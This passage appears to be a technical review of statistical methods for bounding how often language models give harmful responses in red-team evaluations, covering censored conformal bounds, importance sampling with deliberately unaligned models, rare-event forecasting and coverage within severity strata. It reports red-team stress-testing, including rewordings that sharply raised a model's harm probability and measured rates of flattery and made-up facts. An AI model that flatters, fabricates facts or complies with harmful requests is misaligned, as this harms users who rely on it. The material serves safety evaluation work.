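The rank argument behind split conformal prediction also applies to T. With 300 prompts and a 90% target, the lower bound is the 30th smallest T, because ⌊301 × 0.1⌋ is 30. In the example, this is the T of the last harmful prompt to fail, probably close to 20. For a 95% target, the bound is the 15th smallest T, or about 5. The 90% bound holds for all 270 clean prompts but only for the one or two harmful prompts that took longest to fail. To do better, evaluators need a model that can separate risky prompts from safe ones.

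### From a quantile model to a bound

Davidov and colleagues start from a method for conformal survival analysis that Gui and colleagues published in 2024. In a medical study, researchers have to estimate how likely each patient is to leave early. Red-team evaluators set the censoring times themselves, so they know these probabilities exactly. After dividing the prompts into a training set and a calibration set, they proceed as follows:

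1. Fit a quantile model to the training set. For a prompt x and a level τ between 0 and 1, it predicts a number of tries q_τ(x) such that T falls below it with probability of at most τ.
2. Choose a censoring time C for each calibration prompt, then sample responses until one is harmful or C runs out.
3. For each candidate τ, estimate the miss rate, which is the share of prompts with T below q_τ(x).
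4. Take the largest τ for which the estimated miss rate, there and at every smaller candidate, is at most α. The bound for a new prompt is q_τ(x) at this level.

The third step has to allow for censoring. If the budget for a prompt ended before q_τ(x), the evaluators may not know whether T was below it. The estimate therefore uses only prompts with a budget that reached q_τ(x), and gives each a weight w equal to one divided by the probability of the budget reaching that far:

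miss rate(τ) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ × [Tᵢ < q_τ(xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ],

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts and each has a 20% chance of being sampled up to q_τ(x). If 18 of the sampled prompts draw harm before that point, each counts five times and the estimated miss rate is 90/1,000, or 9%. On average, the weights make up exactly for the prompts that the evaluators skipped.

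The method works only if the evaluators choose the budget C from the prompt alone. They may stop at the first harmful response, but they may not extend the budget because the responses so far look close to harmful. After calibration, computing a bound for a new prompt takes one query to the quantile model and no sampling.

### Spending the sampling budget

The simplest design draws the budget C at random, independently of the prompt. Few budgets then reach the large values of q_τ(x) that the model predicts for safe prompts, and those that do receive very large weights.

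Davidov and colleagues instead choose the levels of τ to consider, up to a maximum, before sampling. The prediction at that maximum, capped at M, gives each prompt a planned number of tries f. The evaluators sample up to f tries with probability π and skip the prompt otherwise. Stopping between zero and f would waste responses, because the evaluators could not tell whether T was below f. Sampling past f would add nothing to the estimate.

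The remaining choice is π for each prompt. A larger mean weight makes the estimated miss rate more variable, so they minimize the sum of 1/π subject to an expected total of at most B tries:

minimize Σ 1/πᵢ subject to Σ πᵢfᵢ ≤ B and πᵢ ≤ 1.

This convex problem has a unique solution, πᵢ = min(1, c/√fᵢ). A simple numerical search finds the constant c that uses up the budget. A prompt that needs four times as many tries is half as likely to be sampled.

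For example, suppose half the prompts need 100 tries and half need 900, and the budget allows an average of 100 tries per prompt. The table compares the solution with two simpler rules.

| Rule | Chance of sampling a 100-try prompt | Chance of sampling a 900-try prompt | Mean weight | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for every prompt | 20% | 20% | 5 | 5 |
| Same expected cost for every prompt | 100% | 11% | 5 | 9 |
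| Optimized | 50% | 17% | 4 | 6 |

The optimized rule has the smallest mean weight, though not the smallest maximum. The cap M limits the maximum weight to the larger of nM/B and 1, where n is the number of calibration prompts. The cap also prevents any prompt from getting a bound above M, however safe the prompt is.

### What the guarantee costs

Let γ be the largest possible weight. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to build the bounds, their coverage for new prompts is at least

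1 − α − √[(2γ² + 5) ln(1/δ) / n].

This guarantee applies with high probability to the calibration set in hand, unlike the guarantee of ordinary split conformal prediction. It holds for any AI model and any distribution of prompts, even if the quantile model is poor. The next table gives the guaranteed coverage for a 90% target and a δ of 5%.

| Largest weight γ | 300 prompts | 20,000 prompts | 45,000 prompts | 1 million prompts |
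|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.6% | 86.8% | 87.8% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 85.6% | 87.1% | 89.4% |
| 10 | none | 72.5% | 78.3% | 87.5% |
| 100 | none | none | none | 65.5% |

A weight of 1 means that the evaluators sampled every prompt for its full planned number of tries. Even then, the formula gives only a weak guarantee for a pool of 300. A team that can sample every prompt this many times would do better with the ordinary rank method, which needs no weights.

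The formula allows for a worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. If every prompt has the same 10% chance of a miss, the variance of the estimated miss rate is (0.1 × mean weight − 0.01)/n. With 45,000 prompts and a mean weight of 10, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with the 11.7-point margin in the guarantee.

### Tests on synthetic and real prompts

The synthetic test used 100,000 prompts, each with ten numerical features and a known harm probability. For 90% of them, the probability was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, and for the rest it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. Davidov and colleagues used 45,000 prompts for training, 45,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing. They sampled 500 responses for each training prompt, which would leave about 85% of those prompts with no harmful response. The largest weight was 10. Average calibration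 budgets ranged from 10 to 1,200 tries per prompt.

The second test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic output. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, completed each sentence from its first half. An automatic classifier, Detoxify, labelled a completion toxic if it scored the completion above 0.5. The experiment used about 30 million responses. Generating 500 for each of the roughly 50,000 training prompts would account for 25 million of these, which are in addition to the calibration budget B. Calibration used about 20,000 prompts, with a largest weight of 2.

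Davidov and colleagues repeated the sampling 20 times on the synthetic data and 5 times on the real data, keeping the split of prompts fixed. The target coverage was 90% in both tests. They present coverage mainly in plots, which the table describes in words.

| Method | How it sets budgets | Synthetic prompts | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | no calibration | below target | above target, with needlessly low bounds |
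| Naive | at random, ignoring the prompt | far below target at small budgets, above it at larger ones | below target and highly variable at small budgets |
| Basic | same expected cost per prompt | near target at medium and large budgets, highly variable | not tested |
| Trimmed | as Basic, with the cap M | close to target at all budgets | not tested |
| Optimized | convex allocation, with the cap M | close to target at all budgets, least variable | close to target at all budgets, low variability |

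The uncalibrated model erred in opposite directions on the two data sets, so a fixed safety margin could not have corrected both errors, which is a good argument for calibration. As the budget grew, the optimized bounds on the synthetic data approached the length of those from a model given every true harm probability.

In another synthetic test, with an average budget of 1,000 tries per prompt, larger weights gave longer bounds but more variable coverage. The optimized method with a maximum weight of 100 was about as stable as the trimmed method with a maximum weight of 10, and its bounds were much longer. The formula above gives no guarantee for a maximum weight of 100 with 45,000 prompts, so evaluators who want the longest useful bounds may have to rely on how the method has performed in tests.

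The real test differs from red teaming because toxic sentence completions from a small model are probably much more common than dangerous help from a model trained to refuse. The cap also limits how safe the method can show a prompt to be. With the real test's largest budget of 1,200 tries per prompt and a maximum weight of 2, the cap is 2,400. If responses are independent, a 90% bound of 2,400 corresponds to a harm probability of about 1 in 23,000, so the method could not show that any prompt was safer than that.

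### Coverage for the riskiest prompts

Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that their coverage is marginal. As with conformal intervals for counts, the errors could all fall on the riskiest prompts, so evaluators cannot assume that 90% of the lowest bounds hold. This matters because the proposed use of a low bound is to flag prompts for stricter checks. The ranking may still help with this, but the bound on a flagged prompt could overstate how many tries are safe.

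*History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2026) proves approximate coverage among cases that have survived to a given time. In red teaming, these would be prompts that are still clean after, say, 20 tries. The shortfall in coverage has two parts, one from estimating the censoring probabilities and one that shrinks with the square root of the calibration set's size. Evaluators who set their own budgets would avoid the first. The guarantee does not apply to the prompts that fail fastest, because the group excludes every prompt that has already failed.

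The alternative of calibrating each group separately can go wrong when groups are small. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examines predictions about the course of Alzheimer's disease, where ordinary conformal intervals had too little coverage in 44% of high-risk subgroups. With separate calibration, 71% had too little coverage, and in one rare subgroup the interval shrank to a fifth of the ordinary width and missed the outcomes. These data are medical and the method differs, so the percentages do not carry over to AI evaluations.

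Davidov and colleagues also assume that the classifier's labels are correct, and their proof requires calibration prompts and future prompts to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Users' prompts can change over time, so a bound calibrated in one month may be invalid in the next.

Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, address the second of these limits with PROBE, a method that recalibrates as tasks arrive. PROBE predicts an upper bound on the number of steps an AI agent needs to complete a task. After each task, it raises later bounds if the agent needed more steps than the bound and lowers them if it did not. When the budget does not allow a task to run as far as its bound, PROBE uses an estimated probability that the agent would have exceeded the bound. It corrects for this substitution on other tasks, so the feedback is right on average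 even if the estimate is poor.

In tests on software engineering, document retrieval and instruction following with a 90% coverage target, PROBE came closer to the target than a simpler calibrated method and gave tighter bounds. The formal guarantee is weaker than these results suggest because it subtracts several error terms from the target, including one for chance in the feedback. For a stream of 1,000 tasks, each with at least a 10% chance of running as far as its bound, that term alone is about 25 percentage points at 95% confidence.

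Maor Lotan and colleagues suggest that the same approach could measure how many steps an agent takes before it behaves unsafely. Evaluators making a safety claim would want a lower bound on that number, but PROBE gives an upper bound. Its coverage is also an average over the whole stream of tasks, and Lotan and colleagues leave guarantees for subgroups to future work.

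## The case for estimating rates too low to count

The intervals described so far start from a count of harmful responses, which may be zero. Some harms are so rare that no test of practical size will produce one. If a test of 1,000 responses contains no harmful ones, evaluators can't use it to distinguish a harm probability of one in a million from one in a billion, whatever formula they use for the interval. In a billion queries, the first rate would produce about a thousand harmful responses and the second about one.

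Some researchers therefore argue that evaluators need a different source of information, such as a model altered to fail more often. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) gave the problem its current form. They fix a distribution of prompts and estimate how often the model's most likely next token is a particular one. A token is a word or part of a word, and language models write one token at a time. Only the prompt is random in this version. Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random responses are harmful.

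### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling estimates how often one model fails by using responses from another. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model gives response y to a prompt, and q(y) the probability that an altered model gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the response is harmful and 0 otherwise. The evaluators draw N responses from the altered model and compute

estimate = (1/N) Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ).

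The weight of a response y is p(y)/q(y), which corrects for how much more often the altered model gives that response. The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in five. If the alteration multiplies the probability of every harmful response by 2,000, each harmful response gets a weight of 1/2,000. Among 500 responses from the altered model, about 100 would be harmful, so the estimate would be about (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error would be about 9% of the true value. The evaluators would need 1.25 million responses from the original model to get the same standard error.

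### A few huge weights

Importance sampling works badly if the altered model makes some kinds of harm much more common than others. Suppose the original model can fail in two ways, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, so the true harm probability is 0.01%. The altered model fails in the first way in 20% of responses and in the second way in only 1 in 100,000. A failure of the first kind has a weight of 1/4,000, and one of the second kind has a weight of 5. A sample of 500 responses from the altered model would usually contain no failures of the second kind and give an estimate of about 0.005%, half the true value. If it contained one, the estimate would be about 1%, which is 100 times too high.

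| Harmful responses among the 500 | Chance | Estimate | 95% interval from the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 of the first kind, none of the second | 99.5% | 0.005% | 0.004% to 0.006% |
| About 100 of the first kind, one of the second | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0% to 3.0% |

The estimates average to the true value over many runs, but nearly every run gives half the true value, with a narrow interval that excludes the truth. About one run in 200 gives a hundred times the true value. The nominal 95% interval contains the truth about 0.5% of the time.

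Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If μ is the true harm probability and r is the altered model's, the variance of the estimate is

(μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

The first term is large when the altered model rarely fails. In the second term, χ² measures how differently the two models divide their probability among the harmful responses. It is zero if the alteration multiplies the probability of every harmful response by the same factor. In the example, the first term is 4 and the second is about 25,000. If the responses were sampled from the original model instead, the whole bracket would be about 10,000, so the alteration has made the estimate less precise.

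The evaluators may have no warning of this. A common check is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a response's weight. In the typical run above, all 100 harmful responses have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 100, the highest possible value. Yang and colleagues caution that evaluators can't use the observed weights to certify that the altered model covers failures nobody has seen.

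Long responses make extreme weights more likely, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the original model gives each token 1.05 times the probability that the altered model does, a 200-token response has a weight of about 17,000.

### Tests on harmful responses

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to measure how often five open models comply with harmful requests. It tested 313 requests from a standard test set, without jailbreaks. When each model gave one response without randomness, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of requests and Phi-4 with 1.0%. In 10,000 random responses to each request, Llama complied at least once with 74% of the requests and Phi-4 with 27%.

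To limit the spread of the weights, Angell and colleagues blend the altered model's predictions with the original's. They can also let the original model finish a response that the altered one began, since tokens from the original model have a ratio of one and add nothing to the spread. With 1,000 responses per request, the estimates generally agreed with the harmful fraction among 10,000 responses from the original model. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

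At such low rates, though, the reference values are too rough for a precise test. One harmful response in 10,000 gives a reference value of 0.01%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%, a range of more than 200-fold. The comparison also leaves out requests that produced no harmful output in the 10,000 responses. A request with a true harm probability of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and if it is, its reference value is at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate would look like an underestimate. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, and counts from 10,000 responses cannot confirm them.

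The same paper tests for flattery and made-up facts, two faults that harmless questions can bring out, with 20 questions for each. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer fault.

### Tests against known probabilities

Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probability they could calculate almost exactly. In most of their tests, the event is that a chosen token appears somewhere in the output. Instead of waiting for it to appear, they add up the probability that the model gives it at each step until its first appearance:

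Σ p(token at step l, given the text so far) × [token has not yet appeared].

On average, this sum equals the probability of the event. Every output contributes to the estimate, even those where the token never appears. For the rarest events reported, with probabilities near one in a billion, the standard error of the reference value was about 1% of the value. Estimating such a probability to within 10% by counting appearances would take about 100 billion outputs.

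For each event, they trained an altered version of the model, using a signal that rises as the event becomes more likely and a penalty for departing from the original model. They tested the method on 319 events across two small models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion).

They scored accuracy by quantile log error, the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(estimate/truth)| over repeated estimates. A score of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the truth. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error. Mean squared relative error would be a poor alternative because the squared relative error of an underestimate is never more than 1, while that of an estimate 100 times too high is 9,801. A method that usually underestimates can therefore score well if the repeated estimates happen not to include one of its rare, huge overestimates.

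With 128 outputs per estimate, the average score for the 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities from one in a billion to one in ten million was 1.17, or a factor of about 15. The next table gives the number of outputs needed to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. All events concern ten-token GPT-2 outputs, and the first row is an average over ten events. The last column also accounts for training the altered model.

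| Event | Probability | Outputs needed, original model | Outputs needed, altered model | Saving in computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen token | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times cheaper |
| Three tokens in order, rarest case | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times cheaper |
| Three tokens in any order, rarest case | 1 in 270,000 | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 times cheaper |
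| Three tokens in order, commonest case | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times dearer |

The method is worth training only for rare events, and its advantage was smaller for events that can happen in many ways. Harmful responses can take far more forms than three tokens in any order. When the event is a chosen token, the training signal is that token's probability, but harmfulness has no obvious, direct measure like this. In preliminary experiments, the error grew as the signal tracked the event less closely. The longest outputs in the tests were 50 tokens, much shorter than most chat responses.

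### Reweighting the prompts

Evaluators without access to a model's weights can change the mix of prompts instead. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this with nine templates for school mathematics problems, each with about 100,000 versions that differ in names and numbers. Failures were concentrated in a few versions. On one template, 82% of the failures by the open model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7.

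The method starts by sampling all versions equally. It then moves probability towards the names and numbers that appear in the failures, and repeats this for ten rounds. The estimate uses the same formula as before, except that p and q are now the probabilities of choosing a prompt. The evaluators set both, so they can calculate every weight without access to the model's internals.

Kim and colleagues also draw a fixed share of prompts, between 10% and 50%, from the original distribution. With a share of 10%, no prompt can have a weight above 10, and the variance can't be more than about ten times that of ordinary sampling. A single harmful output with a weight of 10 would still add 2 percentage points to an estimate from 500 prompts, but only 0.001 points to an estimate from a million, the largest sample they used.

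In these tests, a failure means that most of several answers to the same problem were wrong. For an interval of the same width, ordinary sampling usually needed 1 to 17 times as many prompts as this method, and at most 156 times as many. Two models that were both over 99.9% accurate on a template had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Most of the rates the researchers emphasise are between 0.01% and 0.1%, well above the 0.001% that "five nines" (99.999% reliability) would allow. When a model never failed in a million trials, they used the exact binomial limit instead.

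They also checked coverage by computing 100 intervals at the 99% level for each setting and comparing them with a reference value from a billion resamples of stored answers. They report only settings in which at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained that value. A setting whose intervals had a true coverage of 95% would pass this screen about 12% of the time, so some reported settings may have intervals that are too narrow.

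Another method, which requires only the ability to query the model, divides a rare event into steps. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) uses it to estimate the chance of an extremely long or repetitive response. For length, evaluators find a threshold that the responses to, say, 10% of prompts exceed, generate new prompts whose responses also exceed it, and repeat with a higher threshold. If three steps each keep 10% and 4% of the last group reaches the target, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.04, or 4 in 100,000. The method requires a score for how close each response is to the event, which a harmless-or-harmful label does not provide.

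Eshra and colleagues ran the method on 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 queries. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the researchers call the results "controlled reference measures", which do not estimate how often real users would see the behaviour.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the same kind of stepwise estimate to a model's internal activations. It compares this approach with Wu and Hilton's methods on models of one, two and four layers, for events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often found no prompt that triggered the rarest events, so it returned an estimate of zero. Their other method splits each of n prompts' activations into two parts and recombines the parts into n² artificial cases. It avoids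 zeros but tends to overestimate because it treats the parts as independent when they are not. Wu and Hilton corrected their raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but evaluators of a real model would not know those probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depends on how heavily one weights overestimates and underestimates. When both counted about equally, their method was more accurate on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. The recombination method could do better when underestimates counted much more, a weighting that a safety auditor may well prefer.

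### Forecasting the worst prompts

An accurate harm probability for one prompt may poorly predict the probability for another. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the harm probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%.

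A developer may therefore want to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the millions that users send. If F(t) is the share of prompts with a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ.

The evaluation data alone can't provide F for values of t above the highest harm probability observed, so a forecast for many more prompts has to extrapolate.

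Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate with a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Let Q(n) be the harm probability that one prompt in n exceeds. For many distributions, when n is large,

−log Q(n) ≈ c × n⁻ᵏ,

where c and k are constants. On suitable logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set.

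Suppose the fitted line gives a Q of one in a billion for one prompt in 100 and one in a million for one prompt in 1,000. Multiplying n by ten reduces the exponent from 9 to 6, or by a third. Each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a third, to 4, 2.7 and then 1.8, so the forecast for one prompt in a million is a harm probability of about 1.7%. If the second value had been one in 3.2 million, the forecast would be about 0.4%.

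Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten values makes the forecasts sensitive to chance in the evaluation set. The extrapolation also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts. It needs a positive probability estimate for each of the ten worst prompts, but if sampling a prompt produces no harmful outputs, the estimate from the count is zero. As Angell and colleagues point out, Jones and colleagues avoided drawing many samples by using the probability of one fixed harmful output as a stand-in for the probability of complying with the request. This may miss other ways to comply.

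Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates instead. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment, and their forecasts of the worst harm probability matched the second group well. This was an easy test because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first, whereas deployment could involve thousands of times more prompts than an evaluation. Nearly every request also had rewordings in both groups, so the prompts in the second group were similar to those already measured.

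### Lower bounds that always hold

A lower bound on the harm probability doesn't have to involve sampling. For a single prompt, Nazeri and colleagues treat all possible responses as a tree that branches at each token, with a probability on every branch. They search the tree for harmful responses and add up the probabilities of those they find:

harm probability ≥ Σ P(y) over the harmful responses found.

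If the search finds a harmful three-token opening whose tokens have probabilities of 1%, 0.1% and 10%, the bound rises by one in a million. The method assumes that a response that has become harmful stays harmful, so the search can stop there and count every continuation as harmful. Internal features of the model guide the search. If they guide it poorly, the bound is smaller but still valid, provided that the labels are right.

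They compared the new lower bounds with exact binomial intervals at the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens, enough for about 11 to 95 ordinary responses. None of the ordinary responses was harmful, so the binomial intervals started at zero and had upper ends between 3.8% and 28%. The new lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1.3 in a million. For the prompt with the highest bound, the harm probability could still be anywhere between 1.3 in a million and 10%.

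A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. If a developer has promised a harm probability below one in ten million for a certain prompt, a lower bound of one in a million disproves the claim. A lower bound of one in a trillion doesn't support it, because the search may have missed any number of harmful responses. Getting an upper bound by the same method would require adding up the probabilities of harmless responses until almost no probability was left, which is infeasible in a tree with tens of thousands of branches at every token.

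### What each result rests on

The next table lists the methods that researchers have tested against reference values, along with the lower bound, which needs none.

| Work | Main assumption | Reference values | Models tested | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | the altered model covers all the likely ways to fail | counts from 10,000 responses per request | five open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 | weights |
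| Yang and colleagues | the same, plus a training signal that tracks the event | near-exact probabilities, to one in a billion | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | weights |
| Kim and colleagues | enough failures for the normal approximation | resampled stored answers | two open models, up to 20 billion parameters, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | queries only |
| Parulekar and Liu | activations follow a fitted distribution | known probabilities, to one in a billion | one to four layers | internal activations |
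| Nazeri and colleagues | correct labels | none needed | Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 | token probabilities and internal activations |

Of these, only Kim and colleagues report how often their intervals contained the reference value, and only for mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues have much better reference values at much lower rates, but they measure the spread of repeated estimates, which doesn't show whether an interval computed from a single run would contain the true rate. None of this work demonstrates interval coverage for harmful responses at any model size. The developer of a closed model could apply the methods that need its weights, but an outside evaluator usually could not.

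Most of the uncertainty in the running example's high-severity stratum would remain even with a perfect estimate for every tested prompt. Suppose importance sampling showed that all 30 tested prompts had harm probabilities below one in a million. The exact 95% upper limit on the share of high-severity prompts with harm probabilities above that level would still be 9.5%, the same as after 20 clean responses to each tested prompt.

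## Whether intervals must hold within each severity group

In the running example, a 90% interval can reach 90% coverage across all prompts (marginal coverage) and still miss on every high-severity prompt. Evaluators can prevent this by calibrating each severity stratum separately, but they then have fewer prompts for calculating each limit. Statisticians disagree about whether the protection is worth the loss of data. *Classification-Powered Conformal Inference for Zero-Inflated Outcomes* (Li, Diaz-Rincon and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the two-step method CPCI, calls separate guarantees "often unnecessary when marginal coverage suffices".

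Their remark is about separate guarantees for zero and non-zero outcomes, which they also say can leave gaps in a prediction set. The objection about wasted data applies to severity strata too, but the one about gaps doesn't, because evaluators know a prompt's stratum before the model answers and can set a single upper limit for that stratum.

### When one average is enough

Marginal coverage is a reasonable target if every miss is about equally serious and future prompts will have the same mix as the pool. This is roughly true for a developer who uses the limits to plan how much text human reviewers must check, since an unexpected harmful response takes about as long to read whether the request was mild or grave. If the counts also have the same distribution in every stratum, a single limit has the right coverage in each, and splitting the pool only adds noise.

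Setting a separate threshold for each group can make prediction sets too large to be useful. Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, tested prediction sets for photographs of 330 plant species, with about 30 calibration photographs per species on average but far fewer for the rare ones. The average set listed 263 species with a separate 95% threshold for each species, compared with about four or six, depending on the score, with one threshold for all species.

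Evaluators also have no natural place to stop splitting prompts into groups. An evaluator who separates 300 prompts by three grades of severity, two languages and five types of attack has 30 groups of ten prompts on average. Someone could still object that the interval fails for one kind of attacker within a group. Without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual prompt, so evaluators have to accept coverage averaged over some group of prompts.

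### When an average misleads

The opposing argument is that marginal coverage weights each group by how common it is, and the most severe harms may be the rarest. In the plant test, the single threshold covered 90% of photographs overall, but average coverage across species was only 66% when Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the 33 rarest species ten times the weight of the others.

The same thing happens with groups that are known in advance, such as severity strata. Boruah (2026), in *Null-Corrected Conditional Coverage in Materials Property Prediction*, compared single and separate calibration on five data sets, each divided into quarters by predicted value. On the smallest, which had 437 measurements of fatigue strength, a single threshold set for 90% coverage covered 91% of all test cases but only 73.5% of those in the top quarter, while separate thresholds covered 92.5% of that quarter.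 The single threshold fell short in the top quarter on all five data sets, by 6 to 17 percentage points.

Evaluators decide how many prompts to write for each stratum, so a red-team pool also has no natural mix of prompts. A marginal guarantee holds only for the mix in the pool, whereas an interval with 90% coverage within every stratum has at least 90% coverage for any mix.

Suppose ten of the 30 high-severity prompts in the example had each produced 18 harmful responses instead of none. In the pool, 260 prompts would then have no harmful responses and 14 would have one, so the single 90% limit would still be 1. That limit would hold for 91% of all prompts but only 67% of high-severity ones. If attackers sent high-severity prompts half the time, the limit's overall coverage would drop to about 80%. Calibrating on the high-severity prompts alone would give them a limit of 18.

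For claims about grave harms, this argument seems stronger. Evaluators define a small number of severity strata in advance, and they do so because some misses are more serious than others. In practice, though, a stratum may be too small to give a useful limit.

### Separate limits

Evaluators can apply Mondrian conformal prediction, the separate ranking used earlier for harmful prompts, to severity strata instead. The upper limit for a stratum of n prompts is then the count with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among its own counts. The limit is finite only if k is at most n, which requires

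(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, or n ≥ (1 − α)/α.

The minimums for a whole calibration set therefore apply to every stratum: 9 prompts for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

| Stratum | Prompts | 90% limit | 95% limit | 99% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low severity | 180 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| Medium severity | 90 | 0 | 1 | none below 20 |
| High severity | 30 | 0 | 0 | none below 20 |
| All ranked together | 300 | 1 | 2 | 12 |

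Splitting the example by severity doesn't widen the intervals at 90% and 95%, and the limits for medium and high severity are lower than the single limit. At 99%, splitting widens the intervals a lot. The medium stratum has nine fewer prompts than the minimum, and the limit for the low stratum has to be its largest count, the 180th.

A limit that equals the largest count depends on one prompt. The 95% limit for high severity is the 30th of 30 ranked counts, so one prompt with 20 harmful responses would have raised it from 0 to 20. On Boruah's smallest data set, which had 87 calibration cases in four groups, the required rank reached the top of the group 26% of the time.

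A 90% limit of 0 is a prediction that the next prompt will draw no harmful response, from a method that may be wrong one time in ten. The limits of 0 for high severity therefore don't show that the model does no harm there. The rank for 90% is 28, so the limit would still be 0 if two of the 30 prompts had drawn 20 harmful responses each. The medium stratum also has a 90% limit of 0, although six of its prompts drew harm and one drew it 12 times. To say how often high-severity prompts draw harm, the evaluators need the exact upper limit of 9.5% on the share of prompts that do.

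### Luck in the calibration set

Coverage varies from one calibration set to another, with a wider spread in small strata.

When scores are continuous and prompts independent, the spread has an exact form. Let F(s) be the probability that a new prompt's score is at most s. The coverage of a limit at the k-th smallest calibration score is F of that score. Applying F to a random score gives a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the coverage behaves like the k-th smallest of n such numbers. That has a beta distribution:

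coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits the result to Vovk in 2012. The distribution of coverage is the same for every model and every continuous distribution of scores. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that an evaluator gets one draw from this coverage distribution and that the usual guarantee constrains only its mean.

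For 30 prompts and a 90% target, k is 28 and coverage follows a Beta(28, 3) distribution. Mean coverage is 90.3%, but coverage has a 5% chance of being below 80.5%. The next table gives the same figure for other sizes.

| Prompts in the stratum | Rank for a 90% target | Average coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 72% |
| 30 | 28 | 90.3% | 80.5% |
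| 90 | 82 | 90.1% | 84.5% |
| 180 | 163 | 90.1% | 86% |
| 300 | 271 | 90.0% | 87% |

Counts of harmful outputs have many ties, which can only raise coverage, so the beta distribution is a worst case for them. Actual coverage can still come close to that worst case. If one in five high-severity prompts produced harmful outputs, about 4% of pools of 30 prompts would give a 90% limit of 0, which would cover 80% of high-severity prompts.

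This variation is the best statistical argument against splitting a pool. An unlucky calibration set can cause a coverage shortfall of about 3 percentage points with a single stratum of 300, compared with 9.5 points with a stratum of 30. But these shortfalls are for different groups. The 87% coverage applies to the whole pool, and high-severity coverage under the single limit has no useful lower bound.

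*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee about the single interval the user has. For a stratum of n prompts, 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90% requires a rank k for which coverage, distributed as Beta(k, n + 1 − k), falls below 0.9 with probability at most 5%. Even the top rank, k = n, achieves this only if 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 29 prompts.

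| Target coverage | Smallest stratum, guarantee on average | Smallest stratum, guarantee with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 |

The high-severity stratum, with 30 prompts, has barely enough for the stronger guarantee at 90%. Under that guarantee, the 90% limits for low, medium and high severity would be 2, 1 and 0, the same as the ordinary 95% limits. The guarantee also agrees with the exact bounds. With 30 clean prompts and the top rank, the evaluators can be 95% confident of at least 90.5% coverage, which is equivalent to the 9.5% upper limit on the share of harmful prompts.

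### Remedies for small strata

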